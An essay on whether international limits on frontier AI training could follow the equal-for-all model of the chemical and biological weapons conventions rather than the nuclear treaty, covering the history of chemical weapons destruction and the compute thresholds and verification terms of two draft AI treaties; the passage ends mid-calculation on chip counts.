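# Universal AI Prohibitions on the Model of the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions

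## Why the nuclear treaty is called discriminatory and the chemical weapons ban is not

Proposals for an international limit on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to borrow from weapons treaties. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other parties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 forbid their weapons to every party. Critics of AI limits fear a second NPT, in which the countries with the strongest systems keep their lead under international law and the others promise not to catch up. One reply is that an AI limit could instead follow the BWC and CWC and apply the same rule to every party. How good that reply is depends largely on what people have objected to in the NPT.

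### What an AI limit would restrict

Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through a program on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the numbers inside it until it performs well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as a key determinant of what a model can do. Unlike "danger", it is something an inspector could in principle check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and counts the model as close to the 2025 frontier,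 meaning the most capable models at that time.

A compute cap is a legal ceiling on the training compute of any single model. A universal pause is a halt, in every country, to training that would advance the most capable models, until stated conditions are met. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap set below current practice would not stop progress, because training data and algorithms would go on improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. At that rate, after three years under an unchanged cap, a developer could legally achieve a result that had required 27 times the cap when the cap was set. Besides a fixed cap, a pause therefore needs other measures, such as limits on research.

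### Two classes of state

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no other state could still qualify. India first tested a device in 1974. Under the treaty it is still a state without nuclear weapons, and it could join only by giving up the ones it has.

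A state's duties under the treaty depend on this definition. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them, but it does not forbid them to keep their own. Article II forbids all other parties to make or receive nuclear weapons or to seek help in making them. Article III requires only the states without weapons to accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the IAEA's board. Each of the five can therefore block any proposal to change the date that gives it its status.

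Some articles cover all parties equally. Article IV affirms everyone's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits each party to negotiate towards disarmament, a promise the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which the parties were to decide its future. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. That made the NPT fully two-tier, because different classes of party now have different rights permanently.

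Governments had doubts about the treaty from the start, though not all for the same reason. Four states voted against it at the UN and 21 abstained, according to the roll-call the IAEA printed with the text in 1968. India, Brazil and Argentina abstained. France also abstained, although it was about to become one of the five states the treaty privileged, so the abstentions are a poor count of complaints about discrimination.

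### India's charge

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. That autumn, Jaswant Singh, senior adviser on foreign affairs and defence to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests and set out India's complaint to a Western audience in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998) argues that India could not accept a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots". Western governments evidently believe that deterrence works, since they insist on keeping their weapons, so to be consistent they would need a reason why it would not work in India. The 1967 date is not such a reason, because it only records which states got the weapons first.

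Singh's second complaint was that the NPT had become permanent. As long as the treaty had an end date, a government could regard the two classes as temporary. The 1995 extension, in Singh's account, made the existing arsenals legitimate for good, and India concluded that it could no longer keep its nuclear option in reserve.

Singh used the word "apartheid" more broadly, for "differentiated standards of national security". Most of the northern hemisphere, along with Japan, South Korea and Australasia, had its own nuclear weapons or the protection of an ally's. Only Africa and southern Asia had neither. Japan is a have-not under the NPT, just as a non-nuclear India would be, but Japan had an American security guarantee and India did not. Redrafting the treaty would not remove that difference, because its articles did not create it.

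Singh was an official defending a decision already taken, and other motives appear throughout his essay: the war with China in 1962, China's first test two years later, and Chinese nuclear help to Pakistan. A fairer treaty might not have kept India from building the bomb. But Singh named terms that India would accept, "universal, nondiscriminatory disarmament or equal security for the entire world", and offered evidence of good faith. India was an original party to both the biological and the chemical weapons conventions, which Singh attributed to the same principle that kept it out of the NPT. India was also one of the few states to declare a chemical stockpile, which it then had to destroy. This was a much smaller sacrifice than nuclear disarmament would have been for a country with China as a neighbour.

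### One rule for every party

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It now has more than 180 parties, each of which undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, otherwise acquire or retain biological weapons. The CWC opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, counts 193 parties, one state that signed but never ratified, and three that never signed. The CWC bans the development, production, possession, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires every party to destroy any it has.

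The Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions impose the same prohibitions on every party, including the United States, Russia and states that join late. Neither convention has a cut-off date that sorts parties by the weapons they held, or an article that binds only unarmed states.

Both conventions make exceptions, but they base them on purpose. Under the CWC, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder wants it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The BWC has a similar test for germs and toxins. A laboratory in any member country may keep a small amount of a dangerous agent for protective research, but no government may fill shells with it. The CWC also restricts trade in the more dangerous chemicals with states outside the convention. This is a kind of unequal treatment, but a state can end it by joining, whereas India could not enter the NPT's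 favoured class by joining that treaty.

### Kicking away the ladder

A related complaint comes from the history of trade. In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the economist Ha-Joon Chang argued that rich countries had built up their industries behind tariffs and subsidies, then pressed poor countries to do without them. The image comes from the nineteenth-century German economist Friedrich List. Britain, the standard example, protected its textiles for over a century before turning to free trade in 1846, according to Orange Pill Wiki's online encyclopedia entry *Kicking Away the Ladder*. The general form of the charge, known as the ladder-pulling objection, is that leaders in a technology seek rules to stop others from advancing the way they did.

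Gordon LaForge, an analyst at the think tank New America, has made this charge against AI limits. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, grouped together the British AI safety summit, calls for a pause and plans for an AI version of the IAEA. All of them aim to contain AI, and LaForge argued that containment would cement the power of rich-world incumbents and hamper young AI industries elsewhere. The starting positions are lopsided. In one count that LaForge cites, 101 of 109 important machine learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China, and two came from the global South, both from Egypt. In LaForge's summary, rich countries worry mainly about misuse, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", meaning farms, clinics and schools that go without AI.

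Governments have since organised around that second worry. *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) recounts how the series of international AI summits began in 2023 with the existential risks of frontier models and had turned to diffusion and development by the time it reached New Delhi in 2026. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help "pace" the industry. It also reports that China launched its own AI organisation that month with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, and that President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South". Anyone proposing a global cap will have to persuade those 29 governments, among others.

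The strength of the objection depends on whether the forbidden technology would really help a country develop. Critics of Chang, including the trade historian Douglas Irwin, hold that protection mattered less to development than economic stability, education and the rule of law. *Kicking Away the Ladder*, in the You On AI Encyclopedia, summarises the dispute. For AI, the similar question is whether a country needs to train its own frontier model or mostly needs to use good ones. LaForge's examples of missed use are all applications, and a cap on the largest training runs would not affect most applications. But it would affect a government that wants an AI industry, or that prefers not to depend on American or Chinese companies for technology its economy needs.

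### The reply, and who makes it

The reply from the chemical and biological conventions runs as follows.

1. The NPT is objectionable because its text gives some states a permanent right that it denies to others.
2. The BWC and the CWC give no state such a right, and India, which rejected the NPT as discriminatory, joined both.
3. A ban on advanced AI could use the same form of words: no party may train a model above the cap.
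4. So the objection to the NPT does not apply to a universal AI ban.

This defence would not work for some AI proposals. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from Oxford, recommends "NPT+", a regime that combines non-proliferation with norms of use, as perhaps the necessary foundation for governing AI. A plan that begins with non-proliferation divides countries from the outset into those that have the technology and those that do not.

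Supporters of a universal ban usually argue from shared danger, although they would seem the most likely people to make the reply, which applies Singh's reasoning about weapons to AI. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, drafted a treaty that applies its main prohibition to "each State Party". The draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), credits both the NPT and the CWC as sources of its principles and shows no sign of preferring either on grounds of fairness. One article adapts the NPT's least successful promise, to negotiate in good faith about the arms race. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) rests the case on the claim that no country gains from building a technology that could overpower every government.

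The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has published the most detailed draft, written by Scher and colleagues, and its reasoning is similarly practical. They argue that a halt must cover all countries because otherwise the cautious ones would stop while the rest continued towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their governing council would begin with only the United States and China as members, which would be an odd choice if their argument rested on equal treatment. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft's opening article is modelled on the first article of the NPT. In a talk on an earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described the NPT as a deal to let the nuclear states keep their weapons, and cited the biological and chemical conventions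 to show that banning a technology is not a crazy idea. Studies of verification also borrow from existing treaties for practical reasons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews five security agreements for methods that might carry over to AI.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* comes closer to addressing the politics. It proposes that a coalition of weaker states use trade restrictions, partly on the precedent of the CWC, to stop anyone from building superintelligence, "including superpowers". Because weaker states would be restraining stronger ones, the ban would be hard to describe as powerful countries denying others the means to catch up. But the paper's argument is again that everyone is in danger.

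### Equal in form, equal in effect

A rule is equal in form when its text places the same obligations on every party. It is equal in effect when it leaves no group of states with a lasting advantage that it denies to others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows that a rule can be equal in form but not in effect. Every party gives up nuclear test explosions, but the nuclear powers had already carried out more than 2,000 tests. India rejected the treaty, which in Singh's view was "devoted to ratifying the nuclear status quo". It let states that had tested keep the resulting weapons and knowledge, which other states would have to do without.

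This is a problem for the first step of the reply. India objected to unequal rules, but also to an equal rule that came after the leading states had what they needed. A universal AI ban would meet the first objection but may still face the second.

Equal wording still matters because it spares latecomers from signing a treaty that ranks them lower. They can also catch up with an industrial lead over time, but not with a legal status defined by a past date. Unequal effects don't always ruin a treaty, either. India joined the CWC even though it leaves Germany and the United States with far larger chemical industries than most members have. Some members complain about unequal access to chemicals, but NTI traces that grievance to the Australia Group, a separate club of exporting countries. The CWC leaves no country with a lawful advantage in the weapons it bans.

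Scher notes that nuclear weapons give their owner an edge over rivals, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner along with everyone else. If that is right, a ban on superintelligence takes nothing of value from anyone. But the argument does not cover AI models below the banned level, which are already valuable. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), whose other objections to the nuclear analogy are practical, stresses that even one crude bomb changes a country's standing, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually. A possessor, meaning a state whose companies hold frontier models and the chips that made them, could therefore fully obey a universal cap and stay well ahead of a late developer, a state that has not yet built frontier AI and might want to. Taken alone, a compute cap works like the nuclear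 test ban in that it forbids future activity but leaves past results in place, whereas the chemical and biological conventions also required states to eliminate their stockpiles.

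## How the chemical and biological conventions made possessors disarm

A freeze stops further production but leaves existing holdings in place, while a rollback also makes holders destroy or surrender what they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a rollback, and it specifies how possessors must carry it out. *Article IV* contains the duty to destroy, and *A. Declarations* opens the part of an annex that gives the procedure. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, supervises the destruction and publishes the rules for it.

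### From declaration to certificate

A possessor first declares its stock. It reports the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of every storage site with a map of the bunkers, and how many munitions of each type each site holds. It must report any transfer since 1946 of more than a tonne of a chemical in a year, whether it supplied or received the chemical, so one country's declaration can expose a gap in another's. It also submits a general plan for destruction, with cost estimates.

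The state must have secured its storage sites by the time it declares its chemical weapons, and from then on weapons may leave those sites only for destruction. Its staff may carry out maintenance but may not replace the chemical agent or the munition bodies. OPCW inspectors then check the declared count. They seal stores while they work so they will notice if anyone removes stock, and they can put tamper-evident tags on particular munitions for later sampling. Afterwards they return repeatedly, at 48 hours' notice and on dates the state cannot predict.

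To count as destruction, a process must turn the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into something unsuitable for weapons. The state chooses the method but may not dump the chemicals in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. Inspectors have access to the destruction plant for as long as it operates. They check each shipment on arrival, verify what goes into the process and examine what comes out, including the mutilated metal parts.

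The annex sorts weapons into three categories. Category 1, the most dangerous, covers weapons based on the chemicals in the treaty's Schedule 1, such as sarin, VX and mustard agents. Possessors had ten years to destroy these weapons and had to destroy minimum shares of them by interim deadlines.

| Time since the CWC came into force | Date | Minimum share of Category 1 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | April 2000 | 1% |
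| 5 years | April 2002 | 20% |
| 7 years | April 2004 | 45% |
| 10 years | April 2007 | 100% |

Category 2 (weapons based on other chemicals) and Category 3 (unfilled munitions and equipment) had to go within five years, in equal annual portions.

The schedule starts slowly, partly to let possessors gain experience and confidence in one another, and partly so that no state would feel less secure while it disarmed. The percentages apply to each state's own stock, so a large possessor could keep more than a small one almost until the deadline, when both had to reach zero. After seven years on schedule, Russia, which declared about 40,000 tonnes, could still have had 22,000, and Albania, which declared 16 tonnes, could have had about nine.

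A state that fell behind could ask for more time. Extending an intermediate deadline did not change the ten-year limit. The member states could extend the final deadline by up to five years, on the recommendation of the OPCW's Executive Council, and the possessor then had to report on its progress every 90 days. No extension could run past 29 April 2012, fifteen years after the convention took effect.

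Each possessor pays for destroying its own weapons and, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, for the inspections that verify it. Within 30 days of finishing, it certifies that it has destroyed all of them, and OPCW staff confirm the quantities.

The rules do make some distinctions. A state may leave out weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985, which helps only countries that had such weapons. A state that joins after the ten years are up must destroy its weapons as soon as possible rather than within a fixed period, and the Executive Council sets the order of destruction.

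### Twenty-six years of destruction

*In Search of a Chemical Weapons-Free World* (Walker, 2021) lists eight states that declared stocks: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. OPCW documents refer to one of them only as "a State Party", which the NZ Herald reported was widely believed to be South Korea. The eight declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, 95% of it held by Russia and the United States. According to *Destruction*, a page from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), 70,493 tonnes were in Category 1, and OPCW inspectors spent 236,150 working days verifying the destruction.

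Neither of the two big possessors, Russia and the United States, kept to the timetable. Russia began destroying its stock only in 2002, the year by which it should have destroyed a fifth of it. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, put American progress at 27% in March 2004, a month before it was due to reach 45%. OPCW's *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006) records that in December 2006 member states gave extensions to five of the six possessors then in the treaty. South Korea finished in 2008 and India in 2009. Russia, the United States and Libya had until April 2012, the latest deadline the treaty allowed. OPCW figures show that by the end of 2011 Russia had destroyed 60% of its Category 1 weapons, the United States 90% and Libya 54%.

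The convention allowed no further extension, so the members had to decide what to do about a deadline that the two most powerful parties were certain to miss. Under their decision, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), the three states were to finish "in the shortest time possible", name their own completion dates, report regularly and invite other members to visit. The decision imposed no penalty and attributed the delay to reasons unrelated to the states' commitment. *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) classes this as an informal noncompliance procedure, which tries to bring a state back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing.

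The vote was 101 to 1, with Iran opposed. Iran called the American delay a clear case of non-compliance and accused Washington of trying to set up "another discriminatory system", according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*. Iran's ambassador did not mention Russia. Sergey Batsanov, formerly the chief Soviet and Russian negotiator of the CWC, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the quarrel over its nuclear programme.

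Whatever its motives, Iran was right that a binding deadline had proved negotiable. Great powers were not alone in receiving leniency. Albania missed its 2007 deadline by two or three months, reportedly because its incinerator burned out, and never asked for an extension. The 2011 decision still welcomed Albania's destruction of its stockpile as in accordance with the convention.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared stocks remained anywhere. The United States had kept chemical weapons for eleven years after the final deadline for destroying them. The NPT, by contrast, sets no date by which the five nuclear-weapon states must disarm.

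Much of the delay came from safety rules and local politics. Communities near the last two sites, in Kentucky and Colorado, objected to incineration, and Congress told the Army to look for other methods. In 1996 the US Army expected to finish by the end of 2004 for $12.4 billion, according to GAO. Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) quotes an estimate of about $40 billion for the whole programme, from John Isaacs of the Council for a Livable World, a disarmament group. That is roughly $1.4 million per tonne of agent. The last 10% alone cost over $13.5 billion, according to officials in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable*.

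Russia could not have kept to the rule that possessors pay to destroy their own weapons. Walker describes a 1994 American visit to Shchuch'ye, a Siberian depot with 5,400 tonnes of nerve agent, which found weak security, no plan for destruction and no money to carry one out. Foreign governments then paid for much of the work. The United States also helped Albania, Libya and Syria destroy their weapons. The richer parties cared more about getting these weapons destroyed than about making each country pay its own bill.

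### Nine months and no inspectors

The BWC has a rollback too, but it is only one short article. Article II, in the text hosted by NTI, required each party to destroy its biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes within nine months of the treaty's entry into force. The lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov gives that date as 26 March 1975, so the period ended that December. The treaty provided no inspectors to count stocks beforehand or confirm their removal afterwards. Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), who both work for the OPCW, point out in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* that the BWC still has no implementing body. They also note that it is under four pages long, while the CWC is 167.

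The main Western possessors had largely given up their biological weapons before Article II required it. President Nixon's government ended the American offensive programme in November 1969 and destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Britain had already given up its own programme. The Soviet Union first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, but changed its position in 1971 and joined. It then secretly built an enormous programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. One estimate, on the Federation of American Scientists' website, is that the programme had at least 47 laboratories and test sites and more than 40,000 workers.

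Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The two governments confronted Moscow in May 1990 and received a false reply. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, had delivered the draft reply to a deputy foreign minister. The minister told him that "none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation from CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. President Boris Yeltsin eventually admitted that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had come from an accident at a military laboratory, the Jamestown Foundation reports.

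Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too, and had never ended their offensive programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that this belief gave the Soviet programme some of its impetus. Inspections of both countries' laboratories might have weakened that suspicion and exposed the Soviet programme years earlier. Yeltsin ordered it closed in 1992, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not rule out that Russia had kept parts of it.

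### Why the possessors agreed

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times onwards and concluded that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states want to ban it. They found that most successful bans covered weapons that were not particularly effective. By the late 1980s the superpowers' chemical weapons fitted that description. Walker reports that Washington and Moscow judged their stocks too old and dangerous for any military use, and a hazard to people living nearby. The United States began burning mustard agent on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific in 1990, seven years before the CWC came into force. The two countries with nearly all the declared weapons had therefore already decided to get rid of them. The convention gave them a timetable, inspectors and a promise that everyone else would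 disarm as well.

That promise was valuable because a state that cannot afford a nuclear programme may be able to afford poison gas. Iraq's use of gas against Iran in the 1980s sped up negotiations on the CWC, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*. After the Soviet Union broke up, theft also became a worry because two of the Russian depots held portable weapons.

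The great powers also had nuclear weapons, so they still had a deterrent after giving up gas. The list of possessors fits this explanation, although it cannot prove it. None of the eight clearly gave up a usable chemical deterrent voluntarily without something stronger to fall back on. The United States and Russia had large nuclear arsenals, India was about to test its own nuclear devices, and South Korea had American protection. Albania's 16 tonnes were too little to be much of a deterrent, and Iraq's remaining stock was sealed in two bunkers that coalition forces had bombed in 1991. Libya joined in 2004 as part of a settlement with the West in which it also gave up its nuclear programme. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes.

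These motives did not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and good reason to fear the spread of germ warfare, yet it still violated the BWC. A government can sign a treaty because it expects to gain from other countries' restraint and then break it, though the CWC's inspectors made this harder.

### Egypt, Israel and the weapons left out

Egypt has never joined the CWC and has long said it will not while Israel stays outside the NPT with a nuclear arsenal, which Israel neither confirms nor denies having. Several other Arab governments declined to sign for the same reason when the convention opened for signature in January 1993. Israel signed but has not ratified. Walker notes that Egypt and Israel are suspected of having secret chemical stocks.

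The Arab objection is that a ban on chemical weapons alone takes a deterrent from states that have nothing better and leaves nuclear-armed states with a far stronger one. This differs from India's complaint about the NPT, because the CWC has no privileged class. Syria, for example, had built up its chemical arsenal largely as a counterweight to Israel. The same sensitivity affected the 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court. Its provisions on chemical weapons use the wording of a 1925 protocol and do not cite the CWC or the BWC, because some countries wanted to avoid any reference to nuclear weapons, according to Nonproliferation eLearning.

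Defenders of the convention reply that it gives nobody a right to nuclear weapons. Israel's nuclear arsenal would exist whether or not Egypt signed, and governments would never ban anything if each ban had to wait for all the others. They add that chemical weapons are a poor deterrent against a nuclear-armed state, since Syria's stock did not stop Israel from bombing a Syrian reactor in 2007. Members also benefit, because their neighbours must disarm too and the OPCW offers help to any party that comes under chemical attack. Every Arab state except Egypt has now joined.

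The last of these points is weaker than it looks. Libya and Syria joined under pressure, and Iraq joined after an invasion had removed its government, so their membership doesn't show that anyone had answered the objection. The argument that gas is of little use against a nuclear power is better, but if the CWC's possessors gave up weapons of little use, their example is weak evidence that states would give up something they prize, as many prize advanced AI.

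The CWC affects all its members equally where chemical weapons are concerned, but across all weapons it shifted the balance towards states that already had nuclear arms. A government's security depends on that overall balance, and Egypt's refusal to join is reasonable on those terms, even if it leaves Egyptians no safer from gas.

### Whether "destroyed" meant all of it

The OPCW's figure of 72,304 tonnes is the total that eight governments declared. Heydenrych, in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, thinks it quite likely that some stocks remain undeclared, either because governments are hiding them or because nobody has found them yet. Both have happened before. Albania joined in 1994 but acknowledged its 16 tonnes only in 2003. Libya's new government reported chemical weapons materials at two previously undisclosed sites in November 2011, seven years after Muammar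 Gaddafi's government joined.

Syria is the most serious case. In August 2013 a nerve agent attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed a reported 1,400 people. Syria joined the convention that autumn and declared 1,308 tonnes, most of it precursors, the ingredients of the finished agent. Ships took the declared stock out of the country in 2014. Crews neutralised part of it at sea on an American vessel, and plants in Germany, Finland, Britain and the United States burned the rest. The operation was remarkable for taking place during a civil war, and it was much faster than anything the big possessors had managed at home.

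The attacks continued, and OPCW teams determined that Syria had used chemical weapons on several occasions between 2013 and 2018 (Rozei 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Some attacks involved chlorine, which has industrial uses and is legal to possess, so they do not by themselves prove that Syria had kept back a stockpile. Others involved sarin, from which Walker concludes that Syria had either declared too little in 2013 or illegally imported ingredients to make more. In September 2021, eight years after Syria joined, the OPCW's director-general was still reporting that its declaration could not "be considered accurate and complete". Syria denied using chemical weapons, and the other members suspended its voting rights.

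Russia may also have kept some of its chemical weapons. Attackers used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in Siberia in 2020. Russia had never declared Novichok, and it denies responsibility for both attacks. In 2023, when the United States finished destroying its own stockpile, American officials said that Russia and Syria still had undeclared chemical weapons.

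These cases show how much disarmament depended on each possessor listing its own weapons. They do not cast doubt on the destruction of the declared stocks, which inspectors watched from storage bunker to scrap metal. In Syria, inspectors could compare the list with what they found and keep reporting the gaps, which nobody had the power to do in the Soviet Union under the BWC. But they could not make Bashar al-Assad's government complete the list. NTI reports that after Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 chemical weapons sites remained in Syria. The following May, the caretaker foreign minister promised to help inspectors get rid of whatever was left.

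## What a universal limit on AI training would prohibit

Inspectors can test a shell for sarin, but they cannot test an AI model for danger before it exists. The two main draft treaties therefore limit training compute, which a developer can estimate beforehand and an inspector can check. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI agreement, would have preferred to limit what models can do, but developers cannot reliably predict that before training. Both treaties set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, though they forbid different things above and below it.

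### Miotti's compute cap

The treaty Miotti proposed in 2023 sets two compute thresholds. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, each party would have to prohibit "the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, each party would have to regulate developers and require them to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and formal risk estimates. The compute rules would not apply below 10²¹ FLOP, but a separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute.

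The acts that Miotti's treaty forbids are close to those in the CWC. They include possession, so the treaty, read literally, would require parties to give up existing models, which is more than the phrase "compute cap" suggests. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier in 2023. According to MIRI, it was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the United States would have had to make OpenAI give it up. Yet the treaty sets no schedule for deleting models, doesn't require parties to declare the models they hold, and has no procedure for confirming that the models are gone. Parties must report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, a term the treaty leaves undefined, and negotiate later about an agency to check on them.

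The cap sounds more like a freeze in a companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), which describes it as a ban on developing models above 10²⁴ FLOP and does not mention possessing them. Miotti says this is about the size of ChatGPT and argues that the vast majority of AI development needs far less. He deliberately chose a limit that some companies had already exceeded. GPT-4 was scoring at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, and some company leaders expected human-level AI within a few years. The treaty's parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected them to lower as algorithms improved.

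### The MIRI agreement, clause by clause

Article I of MIRI's proposed agreement of November 2025 would commit each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and not to permit work that "materially" advances towards it. It is modelled on Article I of the NPT, which binds only the five nuclear-weapon states. MIRI's version would restrict what every party does at home, so in form it is closer to the CWC. Scher and colleagues call their version stronger than the NPT's because even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many. They cite a protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology before anyone has it.

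Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so in practice the legality of training depends on the agreement's numerical limits. If a developer exceeds them without authorisation, the parties will presume that it is trying to build superintelligence.

| Training compute | Miotti's treaty | MIRI agreement |
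|---|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ FLOP | No compute rule | No permission needed |
| 10²¹ to 10²² | National regulation | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | National regulation | Advance approval and monitoring; no post-training above 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban on development, possession and use | Ban on new training; existing models may keep running |

Before a run in the monitored band, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit an estimate of the compute and let officials examine all the code and data. It may use only techniques on an approved list. One American and one Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. A laboratory in Brazil would face the same thresholds as one in California, but it would need permission from two foreign governments, and Brazil's government would have no say over American or Chinese runs. A different version of the text, *A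 Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), sets the same thresholds but leaves approval to an international agency. If the agency has not replied or asked for more time after 30 days, the run may go ahead.

The limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training after a model's main run, for example to improve its reasoning. Scher and colleagues aimed this rule at models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall published weights, but they can try to limit how much anyone improves the models. People could still use the old models and find better ways to prompt them, since prompting does not change the weights.

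Article V requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, to sit in a declared and monitored site. Chips in separate places count as one group if a fast enough network joins them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Each party has 120 days to find and register such groups. A large data centre could stay where it is and keep its owner. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Other articles, on making and exporting chips, treat parties differently from non-parties.

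Article VIII restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. An international technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal. The stricter version on the book's website restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

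Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to stop algorithmic progress. They cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer alone, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of seven, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them would have to find out whether their work was still legal.

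### How far sixteen chips can go

The chip limit and the training limits fit together. The time a training run takes is its total compute divided by the product of the number of chips and the useful operations each chip performs per second. An H100 can do nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision, and a well-run project might use half of that, or about 10¹⁵. Sixteen H100s would then do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second.

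- To reach 10²² FLOP: 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week.
- To reach 10²⁴ FLOP: 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years.

The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore enter the monitored band in a week without anyone noticing, but would need two years to reach the banned level. The same calculation for larger clusters gives the following results, on the optimistic assumption that they are as efficient as small ones.

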